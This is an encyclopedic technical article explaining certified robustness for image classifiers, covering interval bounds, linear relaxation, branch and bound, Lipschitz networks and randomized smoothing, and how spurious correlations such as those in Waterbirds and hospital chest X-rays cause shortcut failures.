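# Certified Robustness for Neural Networks and Failures Caused by Spurious Correlations

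## What a robustness certificate promises and what a spurious correlation is

Certified robustness is the part of machine learning that proves how a neural network behaves when its input changes. A robustness certificate is a proof that the network's output stays correct for every input in a stated set, most often all the images that differ from a given photograph by a small amount per pixel. A spurious correlation is a link between a label and an incidental feature of the data, such as between the label "duck" and a lake in the background. Networks often learn such links in training and then fail on inputs where the link doesn't hold. Researchers in both fields worry about networks that score well on test data but fail on inputs a person would find easy, which raises the question of whether proofs can also cover failures caused by spurious correlations.

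### Classifiers, margins and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values x and computes a score f_k(x) for each class k. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, the margin is

μ(x) = f_y(x) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x),

the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. A positive margin means a right answer. A large one looks like safety, but the margin at x carries no information about how quickly the scores change as the pixels change.

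A very small change to an image can change a neural network's prediction. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest alteration that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. For every network and image they tried, they found an alteration that was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although the average distortion was only 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise is far less harmful. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the figures hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely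 different images, so a single unlucky training run is unlikely to be the cause.

Adversarial examples work largely because many tiny input changes add up to a large change in the output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a linear score w·x and moved every input value by a tiny ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, the shift is more than a thousand times the average absolute weight. Deep networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them, with the gradient of the loss in place of w.

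The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images that an attack has found. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut a digit classifier's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but that result covers only one attack. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how defences repeatedly withstood the attacks of their time, then failed against stronger or merely better-tuned ones. Adversarial training can fail in the same way because it lowers the loss on the worst perturbation the attack finds, and a worse one may exist. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) gives this contest between attackers and defenders as the reason for seeking proofs.

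### What a certificate states

Take a network f, an image x with correct label y, and a perturbation set S(x), the set of altered inputs that the certificate is to cover. The certificate is a proof that

for every x′ in S(x), μ(x′) > 0.

Equivalently, the smallest margin anywhere in S(x) is positive, which is how Li and colleagues pose the problem. The linear classifier is again the simplest case. With two classes and a change of at most ε per pixel, the margin can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a certificate exists exactly when the margin at x is larger than that. For a deep network, the minimum is much harder to compute, so verifiers usually compute a provable lower bound on it instead.

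Whoever asks for a certificate chooses the model, the set of admissible inputs and the property to prove (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*).

The perturbation set is usually a norm ball. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, while an ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean norm of the change. The definition also allows any other set that can be described exactly and that a verifier can handle. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) states the definition for a general perturbation set and applies it to attacks that alter a patch of the image.

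The inequality above contains the correct label y, which a researcher knows for a test image but a hospital does not know for a new patient. Without y, a proof can show only that the prediction stays the same across S(x). Brau and colleagues point out that if the network is confidently wrong at x, such a proof guarantees that it stays confidently wrong nearby.

The theorem may apply to a slightly different model from the one in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, a function with exact real-number parameters, from the deployed one, which runs in floating-point arithmetic. Some methods also prove their guarantee for a modified classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, and that guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

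Robustness and certifiability are different properties. A heavily trained network may resist every perturbation in a ball even though no available method can prove it. A linear classifier always has an exact proof, but if its margins are small, the proof covers too few inputs to be useful.

A certificate is also a theorem about one image. To describe a whole network, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof covers the whole perturbation set. Each proof is final, but the percentage is a sample statistic. On 10,000 test images, a certified accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about half a percentage point as an estimate for the population the images were drawn from. If new images come from a different population, the proofs still hold for the test images, but the percentage may mean very little for the new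 ones.

### Spurious features and the groups they create

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious when it connects the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the task as intended. If the task is to name the kind of bird, its shape is a core feature and the background is spurious, but the reverse is true if the task is to name the habitat. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between ducks and water. Others come from how someone collected the data, as when only the duck pictures bear a photographer's signature. Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on a spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) note in *Out of Spuriousity* that the presence of such a feature does no harm as long as the model does not use it.

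The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background. Label and background define four groups. The training set has 4,795 images, 56 of them in the smallest group, and the sizes of the other three groups follow approximately from the 95% split.

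| Group | Training images | Background agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | yes |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | yes |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | no |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | no |

After ordinary training, a ResNet-50, a common image network, reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on its worst group, where random guessing between the two classes would get 50%. The average was still high because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data. Under this weighting, a network that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

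Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst, is therefore the usual measure of shortcut failures. It is also a lower bound on the network's accuracy for any future population that mixes the same four groups in other proportions, because that accuracy is a weighted average of the four group accuracies.

Waterbirds was built to contain a spurious correlation, but the same problem has arisen unintentionally in hospital data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images carried a pneumonia label, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen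 negative one. The network trained on both sets scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data.

A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Covering the token would have done little to hide the hospital, since most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify it.

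The gap between 0.931 and 0.815 could have other causes, and the Indiana figure is imprecise because it rests on only 39 positive cases. Zech and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second experiment. They drew training sets of equal size from the two institutions, fixed overall prevalence at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the sites. With equal prevalence at both sites, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease, with prevalence of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, raised the internal score to 0.899 and lowered the Indiana score to 0.641.

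### Why training finds shortcuts

The usual training objective does not distinguish the bird from the lake. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on labelled images, and the network can use any feature that helps lower it. When several features would work, networks tend to use the simplest, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a case small enough to follow step by step. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two numbers, meaning +1 if they differ and −1 if they agree. The third number equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples, the majority, and its opposite in the rest. The remaining numbers are noise. Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label by itself, so the core feature exists only in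 their combination, whereas the third number is predictive alone. The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps to reduce the loss on successive batches of examples.

Early in training, the weights on both features grow exponentially, but the spurious one has a head start of order √d, and the network's output soon takes the sign of the third number. Majority examples then have large positive margins and contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the weight on the core feature almost stops growing. As d increases, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority, even with roughly as many examples as would suffice to learn XOR if the third number were pure noise. The minority examples' margins are about as far below zero as the majority's are above it, so these examples are far from the decision boundary. A proof that the network's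 prediction is stable around one of them would show only that the prediction stays wrong under small changes to the input.

The theorem assumes an extreme correlation, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d. In simulations with a weaker correlation, the network eventually learned XOR, though some of its neurons kept the shortcut. The setting, a two-layer network with lists of signs as input, is also much simpler than classifying photographs. Still, the Waterbirds results fit the same order of learning. After one pass through the training data, the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues had 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% accuracy on its worst group. After 300 passes, its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. We would expect these figures if the network learned the background first and some of the bird later, but accuracy alone cannot show which feature it used.

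### Shifts in appearance and shifts in correlation

A shortcut causes errors under distribution shift, when the data a model meets in use is distributed differently from its training data. *OoD-Bench* (2021) separates two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the new inputs look unlike anything in training. In a correlation shift, familiar features look the same, but a spurious one accompanies the label more or less often than it did in training. *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and the Integrated Effect* (2022) illustrates diversity shift with a move from photographs to sketches, and correlation shift with a digit-recognition task in which colour goes with the label. Most existing test datasets contain mainly one kind of shift, and most methods for coping with shift do not handle both kinds equally well.

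Waterbirds is close to a pure correlation shift. Training and testing contain the same four groups and the same types of background, but the share of waterbirds shown on land rises from 5% in training to 50% in testing. The Indiana X-rays combine both kinds of shift, because images from the new hospital look different and the old hospital marks no longer separate high-prevalence patients from low-prevalence ones.

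A certificate covers every input in a set, however rare. A proof that covered both the duck on the lake and the same duck in the forest would therefore hold however often each occurred, which should be an advantage here. But S(x) has to contain the forest picture, and an ℓ∞ ball is a poor way to include it. Swapping the background can change thousands of pixel values by large amounts, and at a radius of 0.5 the ball around every possible image already includes the same uniform grey image, so no classifier could have correct certificates at that radius for two images with different labels. The definition allows any set that someone can specify, so the remaining question is whether any set we can both specify and certify contains the inputs on which shortcuts fail.

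## How a verifier proves a network correct on a whole set of inputs

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows that a strong attack can miss a harmful perturbation. The attack tried to make a small network that reads handwritten digits misclassify an image of an eight, changing each pixel by at most 0.1. It ran for 200 steps from each of ten random starts and never changed the network's answer. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limit that the network labelled a two.

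A verifier computes with the whole set at once. It encloses the set in a simple shape, computes another shape that contains every possible output of the first layer, and continues this way to the last layer. If the margin is positive everywhere in the final shape, it is positive for every input in the set. The shapes may include values that no input in the set produces, but they must never leave out a value that one can produce, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. A verifier that follows this rule is sound, meaning it never certifies a false property. It may still fail to certify a true one because its shapes are too large. A complete verifier decides every case, given enough time.

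Most of this work concerns networks that alternate two kinds of layer. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. A ReLU layer then replaces negative values with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A very small network of this kind is enough to compare the main methods. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0.5 and 1.5, and its margin is

μ(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.4.

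At the centre of the square, where both inputs equal 1, the margin is 1.6. The verifier must prove that the margin stays positive over the whole square.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one interval for each neuron. Suppose the inputs of a linear layer with weights W and constants b lie in intervals with centres c and half-widths r. The intervals for its outputs then have

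centres c′ = Wc + b and half-widths r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU layer is even simpler. Because ReLU never decreases, it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example, both inputs have centre 1 and half-width 0.5, so the sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [1, 3] and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, these intervals become [1, 3] and [0, 1]. The smallest margin over these intervals is 1 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.4, so IBP gives no certificate.

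The bound is too low because it combines values from two different input points. The sum reaches its minimum of 1 only at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5, while the difference reaches its maximum of 1 only at x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.5. Intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same x₁. Gowal and colleagues remove part of this error by merging the last linear layer with the margin. If two class scores depend on the same hidden neuron, its contributions can then partly cancel before the verifier bounds the margin.

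IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Its input intervals can differ in width, so a user can let some pixels vary more than others. The methods for irrelevant features use this option.

### Linear relaxation and back-substitution

Bounding each neuron with formulas instead of two fixed numbers preserves some of the dependence between neurons. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds every neuron from above and below by linear functions of the inputs.

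ReLU is already linear for a neuron whose sign is known. If its input z is never negative over the set, the output is z, and if z is never positive, the output is 0. The difficulty comes from undecided neurons, whose interval [l, u] contains both signs. For these, CROWN encloses the bent graph of ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. Every α in the range gives a valid lower line. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the graph. Newer verifiers optimise α for each neuron, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes.

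Back-substitution then works from the margin towards the inputs. The verifier writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last ReLU outputs. It replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line, so that the result stays a lower bound. It next replaces each neuron's input z with its weighted sum over the previous layer, collects terms, and repeats the procedure until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function a·x + d that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ follows as for any linear classifier:

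a·x₀ + d − ε‖a‖₁,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean norm of a takes its place.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so its ReLU has no effect. The difference x₁ − x₂ is undecided with l = −1 and u = 1, and its ReLU enters the margin with a minus sign. The verifier therefore needs the upper line, (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and obtains

μ(x) ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − 0.4 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.9.

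The right-hand side is 1.1 at the centre and can fall by at most 0.5 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 everywhere in the square, which certifies the network's prediction there.

CROWN needs the interval [l, u] of every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. It computes these intervals by the same back-substitution, one layer after another. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³, which is polynomial but far more than IBP requires. The method also extends to smooth activations such as tanh, using tangents and chords as the lines.

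Better lines cannot always close the remaining gap. In the example, every other valid upper line lies above the one CROWN uses, so 0.1 is the best result that relaxing this neuron over the whole square can give. *Certified error rates for neural networks* (de Benito Delgado, 2022) reviews semidefinite relaxations, which use more information. These methods describe the output y of a ReLU by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, and relax the conditions on products of neurons together. This gives tighter bounds than linear methods, but the running time of a standard solver grows as the sixth power of the number of neurons. Later versions reduce the running time considerably.

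### Splitting undecided neurons

Branch and bound removes the relaxation error by treating the two signs of an undecided neuron as separate cases. In the example there is only one such neuron:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU returns x₁ − x₂, and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.4, which is at least 0.6.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second ReLU returns 0, and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.4, which is also at least 0.6.

The margin equals 0.6 when both inputs are 0.5, so this bound is exact. Splitting helps here because it makes the formulas exact. With intervals alone, the first case would still give −0.4, because the sum would range over [1, 3] and the ReLU of the difference over [0, 1].

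The same calculation works for any square centred on (1, 1), with each input allowed to change by at most ε.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin for ε = 0.5 | Certifies every ε below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Splitting | 0.6 | 0.80 |

The function is the same in all three rows, so a certified radius depends on the verifier as well as on the network.

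In a larger network, the verifier splits one undecided neuron, computes new bounds for both halves, and splits again wherever the lower bound is still negative. If an attack finds an input with a negative margin, the property is false and the search ends. Otherwise the splitting continues until every half has a positive lower bound, which makes the method complete. *Learning to Split* (2025) points out that a network with N ReLUs can have up to 2^N combinations of signs, so the method is practical only if good bounds settle most branches early. The order of the splits also matters a lot, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) is one of many attempts to find a good one.

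Splitting the input ranges instead would also work for small inputs, but not for images, because halving every range of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image once would produce 2^150,528 boxes.

The finished search tree is a proof that another program can check. In *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof language Lean, each final case carries its own bounds. The checker goes through these cases one by one, so its running time grows in proportion to their number. The leading verifiers combine all these techniques. For example, α,β-CROWN, which won the field's 2026 competition, uses optimised linear bounds with branch and bound and, for small networks, with mixed-integer programming (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

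### Exact encodings and why the problem is hard

Another approach gives the whole problem to a general solver. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logical search with arithmetic. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. Each ReLU has one variable for its input and one for its output, and their values may temporarily violate the ReLU relation. The solver repairs these violations one at a time and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs don't work, so a split is never needed for many neurons.

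Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Among other properties, they proved that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The input set is a range of positions and courses, rather than small changes to a recorded case. The researchers could write down such a set because the networks have only a handful of inputs, each with a physical meaning. No comparably simple formula describes all photographs of one bird against different backgrounds.

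Mixed-integer programming expresses the choice between the two cases with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For an undecided neuron with input z, output y and bounds l < 0 < u, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0. If a may also take values between 0 and 1, these constraints allow exactly the triangle between the ReLU graph and CROWN's upper line. Dropping the whole-number condition therefore turns the exact problem into the linear relaxation. Gowal and colleagues used a solver for the exact problem to evaluate their networks, with a limit of ten minutes per image. If the solver ran out of time, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as open to attack.

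Katz and colleagues proved that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty arises because ReLUs can express logic. Take a formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. The term

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 if at least one is true. A second term, a − ReLU(2a − 1), is 0 when a is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. Now let the margin be the sum of such terms over all clauses and variables. It is zero at every assignment that makes the whole formula true and positive everywhere else. A certificate for the box therefore exists exactly when the formula has no solution, and deciding that is a standard hard problem. The network needs only one hidden layer, and the box is an ordinary ℓ∞ ball,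 so neither shallow networks nor simple perturbation sets remove the difficulty in general.

### Training a network that is easy to certify

The theorem is about the worst case, and training can steer a network away from it. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the interval version, IBP first computes bounds on all the scores over the perturbation set. The training program then builds a pessimistic set of scores, with the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others. The cross-entropy loss L_IBP on these scores is at least as large as the loss at any input in the set. Gowal and colleagues minimise

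κ L_clean + (1 − κ) L_IBP,

where L_clean is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. They start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lower κ to 0.5 and raise ε to its target, because training is unstable without the gradual increase in ε.

Training changes the network until the crude bounds are fairly tight. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3, Gowal and colleagues used IBP alone to obtain an upper bound of 8.21% on their trained network's error rate, and the mixed-integer solver lowered it only to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 2/255, the solver made a larger difference, lowering the bound from 55.88% to 49.98%.

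*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) explains what such a network gives up. It studies networks with the ReLUs removed, where the exact half-width of the output of two layers is |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP's result can be larger because it takes absolute values before adding the paths from an input to an output, so positive and negative paths can't cancel. Without its ReLUs, the two-input example reduces to 2x₂ − 0.4, which has a half-width of 1 over the square. IBP computes a half-width of 2 because it adds the absolute values of two paths from x₁ that should cancel.

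The two formulas agree only if, for each input-output pair, all the paths between them have the same sign. In a product of two d × d weight matrices, this condition leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs free, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10. Mao and colleagues found that IBP training brings real ReLU networks close to meeting this condition, which helps explain why these networks are easy to certify and less accurate on clean images.

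*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) compared training with five relaxations and found that the loosest, IBP, gave the best results in almost every test. This is surprising because tighter bounds penalise the network less for the verifier's own approximation errors. On one MNIST network, IBP training led to 86.8% certified accuracy and CROWN training to 70.2%, although CROWN certifies far more images than IBP when both are applied to the same ordinarily trained network.

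The tighter bounds seem to fail because they are hard to optimise. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is always tighter than another, the best network certifiable with the tighter one is at least as good. But gradient descent may not find that network, and they identify two obstacles.

The first is that some tight bounds jump as the weights change. Consider the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where the input x ranges over [−1, 1] and w is a single weight. For w slightly below zero, CROWN uses the flat lower line and gets a lower bound of 1. For w slightly above zero, it uses the line of slope 1 and gets a lower bound of w, which is close to 0. The interval bound is 1 on both sides. The gradient of the CROWN bound on one side of the jump gives no information about the other side.

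The other obstacle affects even relaxations without jumps. Both u and l in the slope u/(u − l) depend on the weights, and back-substitution multiplies and adds such slopes through the layers. With 100 neurons per layer and only two ReLU layers, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000 in the size of a step in the first layer's weights, whereas the IBP bound is piecewise linear. This complexity makes gradient descent more likely to get stuck.

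This account fits all five relaxations, but it doesn't measure how much each obstacle contributes. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter methods and found that removing one defect usually made another worse. Their results don't show that looseness itself is useful. Some schemes that mix linear and interval bounds during training beat IBP alone, which suggests that better optimisation could still make tight bounds worthwhile. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that current practice usually uses intervals for training and tighter methods for the final verification.

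Theoretical guarantees for interval training are limited. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that networks certifiable by IBP can approximate any continuous function, but that interval certification also has fundamental limits. Even if a good network exists, training may not find it. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that IBP training of a sufficiently wide two-layer network reaches zero certified training error with high probability if ε is small enough. The proof gives no guarantee for larger ε, however wide the network is.

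### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

Adversarial training and interval training err in opposite directions. The loss L_adv on an image found by an attack is at most the worst-case loss, and L_IBP is at least the worst-case loss. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, combine them in a method called MTL-IBP, which minimises

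(1 − α) L_adv + α L_IBP.

The user tunes this α, which is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the slope in CROWN. With α = 0 the method is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure interval training. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the best values were between 0.001 and 0.01, so a very small interval term was enough to make the network verifiable. With ε = 8/255, the best value was about 0.5. De Palma and colleagues observe that larger values help against larger perturbations, where branch and bound is less effective.

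The mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The proof comes from a branch-and-bound verifier, which is run on the network after training. Separating training from verification lets the network keep some of the cancellations that pure interval training suppresses. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller radius, MTL-IBP had higher clean and certified accuracy than IBP.

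De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each score difference to get a close estimate of the worst-case loss. The networks with the best balance of clean and worst-case loss were often not those whose training loss came closest to this estimate, so the mixture's success probably isn't explained by it estimating the worst-case loss better than either part. The best networks' training losses were above the estimate at the smaller radius and below it at the larger one. Two other ways of mixing the terms gave similar results to MTL-IBP, which suggests that being able to tune the balance matters more than the exact formula. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) keeps the interval term but replaces the attack term with one that trains the network to match, on attacked images, the class probabilities that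 an adversarially trained teacher gives for the clean images.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A different family of methods limits how fast the margin can change, so that certification needs no layer-by-layer analysis of each image. A function g is K-Lipschitz if

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

If the margin μ is K-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, it cannot fall to zero at any input closer to x than μ(x)/K. This distance is therefore a certified ℓ2 radius, and computing it from K takes a single run of the network. If K is instead the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores, the certified radius is μ(x)/(√2K), because the margin is the difference of two scores and both can change.

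For a deep network, the product of the layers' constants is a valid K. ReLU has constant 1, and the constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In the two-input example, both linear layers have the constant √2, so K = 2, and the certified radius at the centre is 1.6/2 = 0.8. The radius is exact in this case because the margin is zero at (1, 0.2), which is 0.8 from the centre. The circle of this radius covers the whole original square, whose corners are about 0.71 from the centre.

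The product is exact here because the first layer stretches all directions equally. In most networks, the direction that one layer stretches most is not the one that the next layer stretches most, and the product can then be far too large. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), a useful radius requires an architecture designed to have a tight bound. The usual design keeps every layer at constant 1. Limiting only the largest singular value would achieve this, but the smaller ones would then weaken the gradients during training, as *LipSSD* (2026) explains. Its networks therefore keep all singular values close to 1, which makes the layers nearly orthogonal. One way to do so is to replace a matrix M repeatedly with

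(3/2)M − (1/2)MMᵀM.

Each step turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

Limiting K alone does not restrict which classifications a network can make. Dividing all its scores by a constant lowers K without changing any prediction, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same. Imposing the limit on every layer is what reduces expressiveness. For example, the absolute value |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but the obvious ReLU network for it, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two linear layers with constant √2 each. Scaling both constants down to 1 turns the output into |x|/2 and halves the certified radius. Activations that sort pairs of values instead of cutting off negative ones avoid this loss because sorting only rearranges the values, so a network with orthogonal layers can produce |x| at full size. This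 is one reason researchers developed special architectures instead of adding the constraint to ordinary ReLU networks.

Another limitation of the Lipschitz certificate is that it uses a single constant for all directions. In the example, the margin equals 2x₂ − 0.4 wherever x₁ ≥ x₂ and both are positive, so increasing x₁ from the centre never changes it. The certificate still extends only 0.8 in that direction. If x₁ may range from 0.5 to 100 while x₂ stays between 0.5 and 1.5, intervals give a lower bound of −98.9 on the margin and linear relaxation gives −0.39, while splitting still proves the exact minimum of 0.6. A complete verifier can therefore certify that a feature is irrelevant over a very wide range, provided the feature is a known input with known limits.

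## Randomized smoothing

The methods described so far follow a set of inputs through every layer of a network, which is too slow or imprecise for very large networks. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an image, takes a majority vote, and computes a certified radius from the winning class's share of the votes. It needs no access to the layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the method its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) and proved a larger radius than two earlier papers had.

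Let f be the original network, called the base classifier, which returns one class for each input. The smoothed classifier g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The certificate applies only to g, not to f. Changing f at a single image x so that it misclassifies x leaves g and its certified radius the same, because the noise lands on any one point with probability zero. Anyone who wants the guarantee must therefore classify inputs with g's vote rather than with f.

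### From votes to a radius

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f returns A for a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. When an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the noise is centred on x + δ, and g still returns A if f does so for more than half of the new copies. Since p is all we know about f, the proof has to cover the worst case, which is the classifier that returns A for a share p of the copies around x and the smallest possible share of those around x + δ.

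Moving the centre of the noise multiplies the probability density at a point z by

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

This factor depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst classifier returns A where the factor is smallest, so its region for A is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. For the region to have probability p at x, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The perturbation moves the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, and the share of A falls to

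Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, R is about 1.16 when p = 0.99 but only 0.13 when p = 0.6. For more than two classes, Cohen and colleagues replace Φ⁻¹(p) with half the difference between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B), where p_A and p_B are the shares of the most common and second most common classes. In practice they set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which gives the two-class formula again.

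The same result follows because, for every base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the vote share is a (1/σ)-Lipschitz function of the image. Smoothing thus provides a known Lipschitz constant for any network, whereas Lipschitz-constrained architectures must restrict each layer to get one.

Smoothing can work well on the two-input network from the previous section. At the centre of the square, with σ = 0.5, about 94.1% of the noisy copies have a positive margin. This gives a radius of 0.78, close to the exact distance of 0.8 to the original network's decision boundary.

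No method can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the worst-case classifier could exist. Real networks are rarely that unfavourable, so the true radius of g may be larger than R. The formula also does not account for why f votes as it does. A network that recognises the bird and one that recognises the lake get the same radius if their vote shares are equal.

### Sampling, confidence and abstention

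As Brau and colleagues point out, the smoothed classifier has no explicit formula. For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify n new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true probability, chosen so that the bound is too high with probability at most α.
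4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate and the radius R, with the bound in place of p. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh noise because the votes that made a class the candidate would tend to overstate its support.

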